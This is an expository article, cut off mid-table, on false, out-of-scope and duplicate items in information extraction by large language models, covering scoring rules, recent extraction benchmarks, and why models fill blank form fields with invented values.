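# False, out-of-scope and duplicate items in information extraction by large language models

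## Information extraction and the ways an extracted list can be wrong

Information extraction is the automatic conversion of text into structured records, such as a list of the companies in a news story or a row in a hospital database. Much of its vocabulary comes from the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of shared tests of text-reading software. Sundheim's *Overview of the Fourth Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* describes the 1992 round, in which seventeen systems read newswire articles about terrorism in Latin America and filled in database-like templates. Many users now give such work to large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A user can describe the list in a sentence or two, and the model writes it. Often the list is too long, and the extra items result from different kinds of error.

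### The main tasks

*Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates three tasks with one sentence: "In 1997, Steve Jobs returned as CEO of Apple." Named entity recognition finds the names and gives each a type, here a person and an organization. Relation extraction links two names in a triple of head, relation and tail, here (Steve Jobs, works for, Apple). Event extraction finds the word that signals an event, "returned", and fills the event's roles, with Jobs as employee and Apple as employer.

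A triple can be wrong even when both names in it are right. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) reports a manual review of 50 errors. In one, the model linked Mozart and Salzburg with the relation "notable work". The gold list, which is the reference answer (usually made by people) used to score an extracted list, had "place of birth". In other cases the model reversed the direction of the relation, returning "contains" for "is part of". *RexUIE* (2023) reports that an early version of ChatGPT placed Leningrad inside the Kirov Ballet.

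Keyphrase extraction is the task of finding the phrases that best represent what a document is about. Hasan and Ng (2014), in *Automatic Keyphrase Extraction*, stress that these phrases must be important and topical, so a phrase can appear in the document and still be a wrong answer. *Zero-Shot Keyphrase Generation* (2025) separates "present" keyphrases, which occur word for word in the text, from "absent" ones, which can be correct even though the text only implies them. Extraction in the strict sense covers only present keyphrases, while keyphrase generation covers both kinds. *Automatic keyphrase extraction and annotation* (2026) describes language models as producing both.

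Form filling starts from a schema, which specifies the fields to extract and the type of value each takes. Medical researchers who pool the results of many trials work this way. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 117 publications on automating this extraction and found that the most common targets were a trial's population, intervention, comparator and outcome. When a document gives no value for a field, the right answer is an explicit null.

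### Marking, choosing and writing

Before language models, most extraction systems either marked stretches of the input or chose from a fixed set of labels. The usual marking system, a tagger, labels each word's position as begin, inside, end, single or outside. In the Apple sentence, "Steve" gets "begin, person", "Jobs" gets "end, person", and "returned" gets "outside". The program then extracts the marked stretches, called spans. A classifier picks an entry from a closed vocabulary, such as a list of relation types or disease codes. In both cases, the input or the label set determines the possible answers in advance. A bad tagger might mark "returned as CEO" as a person, but it cannot return "Tim Cook" because that name is not in the sentence.

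A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, slightly simplified, the probability of an answer Y with tokens y₁ to yₘ, given a document X and a prompt Q, is

p(Y | X, Q) = p(y₁ | X, Q) × p(y₂ | X, Q, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | X, Q, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The document appears in every factor, but it only shifts the probabilities. The formula does not confine yᵢ to words of X or to the labels listed in Q. At each step the model can output any of its tokens, and together these can spell practically any string. Training makes copying from the document likely but not compulsory, so of the three designs, only the last can return a string found nowhere in the text or the vocabulary. It can also return entity types outside the given label set, which *Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT* (2023) lists among the model's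 errors.

*Span-Oriented Information Extraction* (2024) describes an intermediate design, in which models rewrite the input sentence with markers around each person or place. Deußer, Hillebrand and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Named Entity Recognition Decoding for Generative Language Models*, go further and restrict decoding, the step that selects each next token, which they say removes any risk of hallucination. This does prevent invented strings, but a model that can only copy can still copy the wrong words. Similarly, a classifier can pick a disease code for which the document contains no evidence, although Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, expect less fabrication when a model selects from predefined options.

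*ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two trained taggers with five language models at extracting the causes of construction accidents from 530 official US reports, after two safety experts had marked the causes in each. It counted a prediction as hallucinated if it matched no stretch of the report, even after normalizing the text. Hallucinations made up none of the taggers' errors, as their design guarantees, and between 2.0% and 87.4% of the language models' errors. The highest share came from a Llama model with three billion parameters that extracted each causal factor separately. When the same model extracted all the factors together, the share fell to 28.8%. These are shares of errors, not of everything returned, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how often the strongest current systems invent text.

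In the same study, between 43% and 53% of the errors by the two Qwen models, which rarely invented anything, were passages that were in the report but matched nothing in the gold list. For the taggers, the shares were 32% and 44%. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) found a similar imbalance in *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, where they checked ChatGPT's responses by hand on four tasks. Spans not in the text made up at most 4.3% of errors, while spans in the text that the annotators had not marked made up 12% to 48%. Some of the second group may be correct items that the annotators overlooked, as Han and colleagues suspected.

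Searching for a string in the text is also only a rough test of whether the text supports it. *RexUIE* records that ChatGPT returned "Coats Michael" where the document had "Michael Coats", so the string was absent from the text even though the person was not invented. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (Liu, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) discusses a better example, a medical abstract to which annotators assigned the concept "generalized hypopigmentation" because of a phrase about melanin synthesis in the hair, skin and eyes, together with other cues. The concept's name does not paraphrase that phrase, yet it is the correct answer. An item is supported if the document gives evidence for it, and deciding that takes a judgement about meaning.

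### Precision, recall and F1

Three numbers summarize how well a returned list agrees with a gold list.

precision = correct items returned ÷ all items returned

recall = gold items returned ÷ all gold items

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a gold list has 20 items and a system returns 25, of which 15 are correct and distinct. Precision is 15/25, or 60%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%. F1 is about 67%. Surplus items lower precision but don't affect recall, which falls when the system misses items.

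F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, and it sits closer to the lower one. Chinchor and Sundheim, in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, explain the attraction by comparing a system with 50% precision and 50% recall to one with 80% and 20%. The ordinary average is 50% for both. F1 is 50% for the balanced system and 32% for the lopsided one, so a developer gains little by returning only the safest few items, or by returning everything in sight. F1 is a special case of a measure with an adjustable weight β:

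F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β to 2 makes recall twice as important as precision, setting it to 0.5 makes recall half as important, and setting it to 1 gives F1. According to Sundheim, the conference organizers adopted the measure because they had no principled way to rank a system with 50% recall and 50% precision against one with 30% recall and 70% precision.

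All three numbers depend on someone having decided which returned items are "correct", and a single label of "incorrect" covers several unlike things.

### A clinical note

In a hypothetical example, a clinical note provides evidence that a patient has five conditions: heart attack, type 2 diabetes, hypertension, asthma and gout. A model is asked to list the patient's conditions, each once and as specifically as the note allows, and it returns nine strings.

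| Returned string | What the note supports | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| heart attack | The patient had one | Correct |
| type 2 diabetes | The patient has it | Correct |
| T2DM | An abbreviation of type 2 diabetes | Synonym duplicate |
| hypertension | The patient has it | Correct |
| high blood pressure | The everyday name for hypertension | Synonym duplicate |
| asthma | The patient has it | Correct |
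| cardiovascular disease | A heart attack falls under this heading | Too general |
| high cholesterol | Nothing | Unsupported item |
| breast cancer | The patient's mother had it | Out-of-scope item |
| (gout, not returned) | The patient has it | Missed item |

A synonym duplicate is a second name for something already in the list, such as "T2DM" when the list already contains "type 2 diabetes mellitus". Either name would be correct alone, so a program that checks one string at a time will not find the duplicate. The usual remedy is to merge the names after extraction.

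"Cardiovascular disease" is true of this patient, but it is wrong to list it because the note contains a more precise term, "heart attack", and the general term adds no information beside it. If the model had returned only the general term, the error would look the same but be worse, because the reader would not learn about the heart attack.

An unsupported item is a returned item for which the source document gives no evidence. This is a narrower sense of hallucination than usual. Alansari and Luqman apply the word to any fluent output that is factually inaccurate or lacks outside support. They distinguish intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, from extrinsic hallucination, which adds something the source does not contain. "Type 1 diabetes" would be intrinsic here. "High cholesterol" is extrinsic, and it may even be true, since many people with diabetes and a heart attack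 have it. It is still an error, because the task was to report what the note supports, and a doctor reading the list would assume the note supports every item.

"Breast cancer" is an out-of-scope item because the note mentions it as a relative's disease, and the task did not ask for relatives' diseases. Searching the note for the words would not reveal the error, since they do appear there. The same string would be correct in a family history field if the schema had one.

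A scoring program may treat these five surplus strings more or less alike, or quite differently, depending on its rules.

### What earlier extractors got wrong

Researchers were sorting extraction errors by type before language models were used for extraction. Hasan and Ng ran four keyphrase extractors on 100 documents, 25 each of paper abstracts, news articles, scientific papers and meeting transcripts. One extractor was a standard baseline that favours words frequent in the document and rare elsewhere; the other three were among the best of the time. Hasan and Ng checked the output by hand and found four main types of error.

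| Type of error | What happened | Share of all error |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneration | A wrong phrase shared a frequent word with a right one | 28–37% |
| Infrequency | The system missed a keyphrase that occurred only once or twice | 24–27% |
| Redundancy | The system returned a second name for a correct keyphrase | 8–12% |
| Evaluation | The scoring program failed to recognize an equivalent of a gold phrase | 7–10% |

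Hasan and Ng's example is a news story about the sprinter Ben Johnson, who lost an Olympic gold medal over a drug test. "Olympics" is a keyphrase of the story, but many systems that returned it also returned "Olympic movement", which is not a keyphrase. Many extractors scored a phrase by adding up the scores of its words, so a frequent word raised the score of every phrase that contained it. The same method ranked "100-meter dash" too low, because the story mentions it only once. Returning "Olympic games" as well as "Olympics" was a redundancy error, though Hasan and Ng concede that some researchers would not penalize it. A system that returned only "Olympic games" would have lost credit for a right answer, which they regard as a defect of the evaluation program, not the extractor.

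Papagiannopoulou and Tsoumakas (2019) praise the analysis in *A Review of Keyphrase Extraction* but point out that its sample was small. The four ranges add up to at most 86%, so some of the error falls outside them. The analysis has no category for invented phrases. Extractors of that period typically collected candidates from the document and then ranked them, so an invented phrase like "high cholesterol" in the clinical note could not normally arise.

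"Overgeneration" has a narrower meaning in that table than it had before. Chinchor's *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics* introduced it for the 1991 conference as the number of spurious fills, meaning template slots that a system filled but the answer key left blank, divided by the total number of fills the system gave. In a sample score report, 21 of the 109 fills for one slot were spurious, so overgeneration was 19%. The measure counted spurious fills regardless of why the system produced them. Its stated purpose was to deter developers from trying to raise their scores by answering too much.

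Hasan and Ng used "overgeneration error" only for a wrong phrase returned because it shares a frequent word with other phrases in the text. They counted second names for the same item separately, as redundancy errors. By their definitions, two of the five surplus strings in the clinical note are redundancy errors and none is an overgeneration error. An extractor of their day would have overgenerated if, for example, it had returned "diabetes clinic" because "diabetes" appeared often in the note.

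For language models, the broad meaning of over-generation is again the useful one, but it has to cover lists of any kind, not only filled-in blanks. Over-generation then means returning more items than the task and the document warrant, for whatever reason. This includes all five surplus strings. It also combines two categories in Hasan and Ng's 2014 figures, overgeneration and redundancy, which together account for 36% to 49% of the error they found.

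## How scoring rules count extra items, variants and blank fields

A scoring program must match returned strings to gold items, and there is more than one sensible rule for doing so. For the clinical note, where the gold list has five conditions and the model returned nine strings, three common rules give three different scores.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match: a string is correct only if it equals a gold string | 4/9 | 4/5 | 0.57 |
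| Synonym credit: any name for a gold condition is correct | 6/9 | 4/5 | 0.73 |
| Merging: the program combines all names for a condition, then counts | 4/7 | 4/5 | 0.67 |

Recall is the same under every rule because the model found four of the five conditions and missed gout. Exact match counts "T2DM" and "high blood pressure" as errors, just as it does "high cholesterol". Synonym credit counts the first two terms as additional correct answers. Merging reduces the nine strings to seven conditions, so only the too-general, unsupported and out-of-scope strings lower precision.

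### Repetition and hedging

Giving credit for synonyms rewards repetition. If the model adds "HTN" and "adult-onset diabetes", which are other names for conditions already in the list, precision rises from 6/9 to 8/11 and F1 from 0.73 to 0.76, although a doctor reading the list learns nothing new. With enough synonyms, F1 approaches 0.89 even though "high cholesterol" and "breast cancer" are still in the list. If the model instead leaves out the duplicates "T2DM" and "high blood pressure", F1 falls to 0.67.

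Exact match penalizes second names, but returning them can still raise the average score because the annotators could have chosen either name. For example, if the list has no other duplicates and the annotators are equally likely to have chosen "T2DM" or "type 2 diabetes", returning one name gives an F1 of 0.67 when it matches their choice and 0.50 when it does not, for an average of 0.58. Returning both gives 0.62.

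Merging removes this incentive, since the list scores 0.67 whichever name or names it contains. But duplicates then no longer affect the score, so a developer who cares about them needs a separate uniqueness score. One-to-one matching is a compromise that accepts synonyms but lets each gold item match only one returned string, so "T2DM" and "type 2 diabetes" count as one correct item and one surplus item. The nine strings then get 4/9 and 0.57 again. This rule doesn't reward repetition, but it penalizes a harmless second name as heavily as an invented disease.

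A program that treats the answer as a set drops exact copies before counting, so returning "asthma" three times does not lower the score. A program that treats it as a multiset keeps the copies. If the gold list contains "asthma" once, the three copies count as one match and two surplus items, and exact-match precision falls from 4/9 to 4/11. A set suits a list of a patient's conditions but not a bank statement, where two identical payments on the same day may both be real and a system could omit one without lowering its score. Neither method counts "T2DM" as a duplicate, since it is a different string.

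### Matching whole records

Many tasks ask for records with several fields each, such as a patient's medications with their doses and start dates. The scoring program must match returned records to gold records before it can compare their fields. Several benchmarks from 2026, each a fixed set of documents, gold answers and scoring rules, do this matching in different ways.

Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest one-to-one pairing between two groups. The cost of pairing two records is the number of fields on which they disagree. Here is a hypothetical medication list:

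| Record | Drug | Dose | Time | Started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold A | aspirin | 75 mg | morning | May |
| Gold B | ramipril | 5 mg | morning | June |
| Returned 1 | aspirin | 75 mg | morning | June |
| Returned 2 | aspirin | 75 mg | evening | July |

Returned 1 differs from Gold A on one field and from Gold B on two. Returned 2 differs from Gold A on two fields and from Gold B on four. The algorithm puts these counts in a grid, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 4 in the bottom row. It subtracts each row's smallest number from that row, then does the same for each column. This lowers the total of every complete pairing by the same amount, so the pairing with the lowest total stays the same. The grid is now 0 and 0 above 0 and 1. Pairing Returned 1 with Gold B and Returned 2 with Gold A uses only zeros, so it has the lowest total. Larger grids often need more rounds of subtraction.

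The algorithm's pairing gets four of the eight fields right. A nurse would pair Returned 1 with Gold A, because they describe the same drug at the same dose and time, and would conclude that the system listed aspirin twice and missed ramipril. That pairing gets only three fields right. The algorithm reaches four by counting "morning" and "June" as correct for ramipril, which the system never found. The rules of Zhang and colleagues give a record's name no more weight than its other fields, so such coincidences can raise a score, though they should be rare in records with many distinctive values. The rules do penalize extra records, because each gold record can match only once, and further copies lower precision but not recall.

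In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) apply the same algorithm to 1,777 US government forms, which they filled with made-up values so that they knew the right answers. They acknowledge that their matching does not penalize a value attached to the wrong field within a row.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, compare lists by position instead, so the third returned entry must equal the third gold entry. The nine strings the model returned from the clinical note score 2/5, because they match the gold list only in the first two places before "T2DM" pushes everything after it down. If the model had put its surplus strings at the end, the score would have been 4/5. Singh and colleagues defend the rule for receipts and speaker turns, where order matters, and acknowledge that it can penalize unordered lists too heavily.

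*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name, uses a language model to pair the records. This judge receives both lists and the criteria for each field, and returns the matched pairs, the missed gold records and the spurious ones. It can match "T2DM" with "type 2 diabetes", which a string comparison cannot. But the score depends on the judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the six models tested include two later Gemini models. The rules of Zhang and colleagues use no model, so the same answer always gets the same score.

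### Averaging over documents

A micro average is one score calculated from the combined counts of all documents, while a macro average is the mean of the documents' separate scores. Suppose a system has an F1 of 0.57 on the clinical note and 0.90 on a long register with 100 gold items, where it returns 100 items and 90 are correct. The macro average is 0.74, but the micro average is 0.88 because the register supplies nearly all the items.

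How results are combined across document groups can change a headline figure severalfold. Ferguson and colleagues used five groups of documents. One group, company filings with a 369-field schema, accounts for 84% of all field evaluations, and every model scored zero on it. The pooled pass rate, the share of fields that met their matching criteria, was therefore 4.6%. Without the filings it was 28.0%, and the plain mean of the five group rates is 21.6%.

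Zhang and colleagues pool the fields within each document and then take an unweighted mean over documents, so a bankruptcy list with 86,242 values counts as much as a one-page form. The published F1 can therefore differ from the F1 calculated from the published precision and recall. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on long documents, mean precision was 83.7% and mean recall was 26.5%, which would give an F1 of about 40%, but the mean of the documents' F1 scores was 27.9%.

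### Blank fields

The right answer for many fields in a form is null. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish a null from a missing field, because a null start date indicates that the document gives none, while a missing field may mean that the system stopped early. They record an omission if the gold answer has a value and the field is missing from the output. They record a hallucination if the gold answer is null and the system returns a value, which is a spurious fill under Chinchor's 1991 rules.

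The program assigns this label by comparing the output with the gold answer, so the label does not always identify an unsupported item. If a field asks for the patient's own cancers and the gold answer is null, "breast cancer" gets the label even if the note mentions it. A correct value that the annotators overlooked also gets the label. But if a model invents a dose where the document gives a different one, the program records an ordinary wrong value. A count of hallucinations under this rule can therefore be too high or too low.

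Zhang and colleagues treat a missing field as a null and give credit for every correct null because, they say, a system should not lose points for faithfully reporting a blank. Under this rule, a system can score well on a mostly blank form without extracting anything. If 80 of a form's 100 fields are blank, a program that returns null for every field scores 0.80. A system that reads all 20 values correctly but invents values for 30 of the blanks scores 0.70.

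| Answer | F1 with credit for nulls | F1 counting values only |
|---|---|---|
| Null in every field | 0.80 | 0 |
| All 20 values right, 30 blanks filled | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The two rules rank the systems in opposite orders. Counting only values seems closer to what most users want from a form reader, since an empty record is useless. But it gives no credit for the 50 fields that the second system correctly left blank. When a benchmark does credit nulls, comparing each system with an all-null answer is a useful check. This comparison matters most for very large schemas, such as the tax returns that Zhang and colleagues include, which have more than 1,300 fields, some of them for sub-forms the taxpayer did not file.

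Zhang and colleagues count every single-value field in both denominators, so an invented value in a blank field lowers recall as much as precision. The two scores can differ only when records are missing or surplus, so precision that is lower than recall does not indicate invented values in blank fields. An unmarked checkbox counts as "false", but a checkbox on a page that the filing does not include counts as null.

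In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) use only messages that contain every requested value, so null is never the right answer. Their data therefore cannot show whether a model fills in fields that should be blank, and part of their scoring would encourage it to. To compare prompting methods, they award 10 points for a flawless record and deduct 1 for each wrong value or extra field, 2 for each missing value or field, and 15 for a failed response. A model that is unsure of a value loses 2 points if it returns null but only 1 if it guesses wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that wrong values are the more dangerous error because they can corrupt later processing unnoticed.

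With this point system, Tenckhoff and colleagues compared describing the schema in the prompt with also enforcing it while the model writes. Enforcement cut missing values and fields from 2,879 to 1,169 but raised wrong values and extra fields from 14,171 to 20,652. Prompting alone was the best method for 11 models and enforcement for 8. Over all models combined, enforcement scored about 53,000 points and prompting alone about 34,000, mainly because prompting alone led to 1,597 failed responses and enforcement to 18. Tenckhoff and colleagues trace the high number of failures under prompting alone to one family of small models.

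### Extra entries that cost nothing

The main measure in *The Structured Output Benchmark* is Value Accuracy:

Value Accuracy = gold fields whose returned value matches exactly ÷ all gold fields

Each entry in a list counts as a field. The formula doesn't include the number of returned items, so the score is a strict form of recall. A model that returns every gold value and adds a few invented items at the end of a list can score 100%. But an invented detail inside a gold field lowers the score. In one example from Singh and colleagues, the source calls someone a "country music artist" and the model wrote "American country music artist", which made that entry wrong.

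Singh and colleagues limit the loophole with a second test, which calculates an F1 score for the overlap between the fields and list positions in the answer and those in the gold record. For ordinary text, an F1 below 0.95 reduces the whole record's Value Accuracy to zero. If a record has 20 gold fields and the model returns all of them, two extra entries don't affect Value Accuracy, but a third reduces it to zero. For text taken from scanned pages or meeting transcripts, the threshold is 0.90 and the penalty is gradual, so four extra entries have no effect and a fifth lowers the score by about 2%.

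The clinical list would fall well below both thresholds. With its surplus strings at the end, it has a raw score of 0.80, but its nine entries against five in the reference give an overlap F1 of 0.71. The final score would be zero if scored as ordinary text and about 0.50 if scored as a transcript. The test depends only on the number of entries, so a synonym duplicate and an invented disease have the same effect.

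### What the benchmarks found

Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 35 documents, for which people had entered 12,867 gold values by hand. The models had to answer in JSON, a text format for nested records that other programs can read. None of the 42 attempts at the seven company filings produced valid output. In 19, the model returned nothing usable, and in 20 it left a stray comma before a closing bracket, which strict JSON readers reject. The 0% result is therefore largely about output format, and some of the rejected answers may have contained many correct values. With the providers' own settings for enforcing a schema, the filings stayed at 0% and valid output across all documents fell from 51% to 37%.

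By July 2026, some systems could complete much larger schemas than in February. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, and the open model Qwen3.6 35B both completed every tax return with more than 1,300 fields and scored above 80% on the documents with the largest schemas. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned no output even for a schema with 152 fields.

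Document length was the larger obstacle. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. Its high precision and low recall on long documents suggest that it extracted values correctly but stopped early. Surplus records were less of a problem in this benchmark. Across all systems and length ranges, recall exceeded precision by more than two percentage points only for one commercial service on medium-length documents (80.9% against 77.4%). However, a system that both omits and duplicates records could show no gap between precision and recall.

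Singh and colleagues tested 21 models on 5,000 text passages, 209 scanned pages and 115 meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time on the passages, but the best Value Accuracy of any model was 83.0% on passages, 67.2% on scanned pages and 23.7% on meetings. Output that follows the schema can therefore still contain wrong values, though exact matching exaggerates how often this happens. It marks "United States" wrong when the expected answer is "American", and "First of December" wrong when the expected answer is "December 1st". Matching by position may also lower the meeting scores, since people could reasonably list the same action items in a different order.

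Scores per field are also much higher than scores per document, because one wrong field makes the whole document count as wrong. The best models in *LLMStructBench* had an F1 of 0.96, with partial credit for near misses, but got only about 52% of the messages entirely right. In *VAREX*, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.0% of fields and 82.8% of forms right. Barzelay and colleagues estimate that about 1.5% of the gold values in *VAREX* are wrong, so the best models are close to the limit of what the benchmark can measure.

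Some of these researchers have a commercial interest in the results. Zhang and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which sells an extraction service called LlamaExtract. Its most expensive version came first in their July ranking with 95.6%, ahead of Codex with 93.6%. LlamaIndex's *Introducing ExtractBench* labels the product "Ours". For many of the real documents, a value became part of the gold answer when several extraction systems agreed on it, so an error they all shared could pass as correct. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, and their ranking includes the company's own extraction model, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth of 21. Neither case shows that the scores are wrong, and both teams published their data and scoring code, but an independent rerun would be stronger evidence than the ranking alone.

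The newest results also come from LlamaIndex, whose own product did not come first this time. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten coding agents and eight configurations of specialized services on artificial documents designed to be hard for the best systems. The strongest general-purpose agents, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, beat the specialized services on both value F1 and the share of documents without any error, but cost more per page. No system got more than 61% of the documents completely right.

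## Values invented for fields the document leaves blank

Suppose a hospital's schema has a required field for smoking status with three permitted values, "never", "former" and "current", and the clinical note does not mention smoking. The truthful answer is null, but the schema doesn't permit it, so the model must write one of the three words or break the format. The patient has had a heart attack, so "former" is a plausible guess. The validator, the program that checks the record against the schema, accepts the guess because it is a permitted value. In the database, the guess looks the same as a value taken from a note.

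Constrained decoding removes the option of breaking the format. Before each token, the decoder blocks every token that would violate the schema and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. If V is the set of permitted answers, the new probability of an answer v is

p′(v) = p(v) ÷ (sum of p(u) over all u in V)

For example, if each answer is a single token, a model might assign a probability of 90% to null, 6% to "former", 3% to "never" and 1% to "current". If the decoder blocks null, which is both the correct answer and the most likely one, the probabilities of the other three rise to 60%, 30% and 10%.

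Vendors' guarantees also concern the form of the output. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the documentation for its schema-enforcing feature, promises that the model will not omit a required field or return a value outside the permitted set. A thread on the company's forum, *API rejects valid JSON schema*, quotes a further rule that every field must be required, so a developer who wants an optional field has to add null as a permitted value. This is easy to forget. An example schema from OpenAI for research papers has fields for the title, authors, abstract and keywords, and none of them permits null. If a paper has no abstract, the model can return an empty string or invent an abstract.

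*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five small models with and without constrained decoding. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid output from between 78.6% and 92.9% to 100%. It fixed missing fields and numbers written as text, but not failures to follow the meaning of the instruction. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this remaining type of failure "wrong answer, valid schema".

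Sometimes the prompt itself causes the model to return a false value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting records from images, requires a model that cannot find a required free-text value to write "#", a placeholder that a later program can recognize. For a closed list with no default, the model must return the first permitted value. If a list for smoking status began with "never", this rule would record patients whose notes omit smoking as never having smoked.

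### Changing only the format

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested whether the form itself causes invention. The inputs were 40 social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, so nothing in them showed how people had reacted. Thirteen models had to describe the reaction in three formats: in prose, in a schema that permitted "insufficient evidence" or null, and in a schema with required fields and no such option. These are some of the results, as the percentage of answers that invented a reaction:

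| Model | Prose | Schema with a way out | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |

The format clearly affected GPT-5.5, since the input and the question stayed the same. Ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction 100% of the time when the fields were required, but the requirement accounts for less of this than the figure suggests. Nine of the ten were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and seven of those nine had already invented a reaction at least 88% of the time when answering in prose. Haiku and Opus kept their rates low mostly by refusing in prose where the schema required JSON. These refusals were honest, but a program expecting a record would treat them as a crash.

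A second test used 20 support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. The customer mood field was a closed list with no null option, and GPT-5.5 invented a mood for all 20 tickets. It invented no customer quotations, because that field took free text and the model could write "no quote available". When given the transcripts, all four commercial models filled every field correctly. At least for GPT-5.5, closed lists without a null option are therefore riskier than free-text fields.

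A minimum list length creates a similar problem. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave eight open-weight models 105 real documents that contained no item of the requested kind, such as emails without a request. With no minimum, the models still returned at least one item 34.9% of the time. A minimum of one raised this to 42.3% when the schema was only shown in the prompt, and to 82.4% when the decoder enforced it. In most of the other enforced cases, the model presumably wrote a placeholder such as "none found" because it could not return an empty list. They also found that 7.7% of 9,542 real schemas required at least one entry in some list of strings or objects.

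### Why models guess

The best-known explanation is that training rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is never worse. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

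p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

The argument does not carry over directly to forms, where null can be the correct answer and a benchmark can give it full credit. Suppose the gold answer has a 40% chance of being null, and the model's best guess has a 50% chance of being right when it isn't. Answering null then scores 0.4 points on average, and guessing scores 0.3. Right-or-wrong grading favours guessing on a form only when the guess is more likely to be correct than null. Kalai and colleagues did not test form filling, so a tendency to guess learned from question answering is a plausible cause of false fills but has not been shown to be one.

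*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" during training and found that the reward directly controlled the balance between accuracy and invention. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. This experiment, too, tested question answering. Usman also attributes the differences among the Claude models to training, because they do not follow model size. That explanation is reasonable, but it can't be confirmed from three models whose training is not public.

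Alternatively, models may detect that the information is missing and answer anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first word of each answer, the researchers took the model's highest score for any token that would begin an answer and subtracted its highest score for any token that would begin something like "I don't know". A positive difference, or margin, means that the model leans towards answering. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore carry some information about what they cannot answer, yet they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in the earlier layers pushed the models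 towards answering, and later ones counteracted this, often too weakly.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues call this a failure of control, not of knowledge. There is good evidence that both happen, but weaker evidence that the signal was present in the 27% that went wrong, since with a separation of 81% the models may have misjudged some of those questions. Barali and Paudel give a more direct example. They let Qwen3.5-9B write out its reasoning before it answered, and a phrase search found mentions of the shortage of items in the reasoning for 88–89% of the lists that the model then padded. Reasoning also raised the share of padded lists from 43–47% to 81–83%.

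Of these explanations, only pressure from the format has experiments on forms behind it.

### Measuring false fills

One direct test is to give a model only text that lacks the value. Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025) did this with Argentine court rulings on traffic accidents in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*. The task was to extract disability percentages and compensation amounts from passages that a search step had picked as likely to contain them, but some of those passages didn't. Vargas and colleagues collected 30 rulings' worth of such passages and ran two LLaMA-2 models on them before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Fine-tuning improved the 7-billion-parameter model by 47.78 percentage points. The 70-billion-parameter model improved by only 7.78 points because it had seldom invented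 values before fine-tuning.

Vargas and colleagues first trained on 1,120 examples, but some paired a passage with a value it did not contain, which taught the models to produce values without evidence. Removing these examples left 861 and raised accuracy by 9.4 points. They did not try keeping the passages and labelling them as empty, which would have taught the models to return a blank.

They also tried to detect invented values by their token probabilities. The test flags a value if its least likely token has a probability below a threshold. No threshold worked, because some correct values contained a very unlikely token and some wrong values contained only likely ones. A token's probability measures how likely it is to follow the preceding text, and an invented amount can be a very likely continuation. Constrained decoding can make the test even less useful if the test uses the rescaled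 probabilities. In the smoking example, rescaling raises the probability of "former" from 6% to 60% without any new evidence.

Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction*, split eight US dam licences into 209 passages and asked seven models for 17 fields from each, such as the dam's name and its minimum water flow. They conclude that very high recall is a sign of hallucination. Their own results include counterexamples:

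| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, one prompt | 0.189 | 0.987 |
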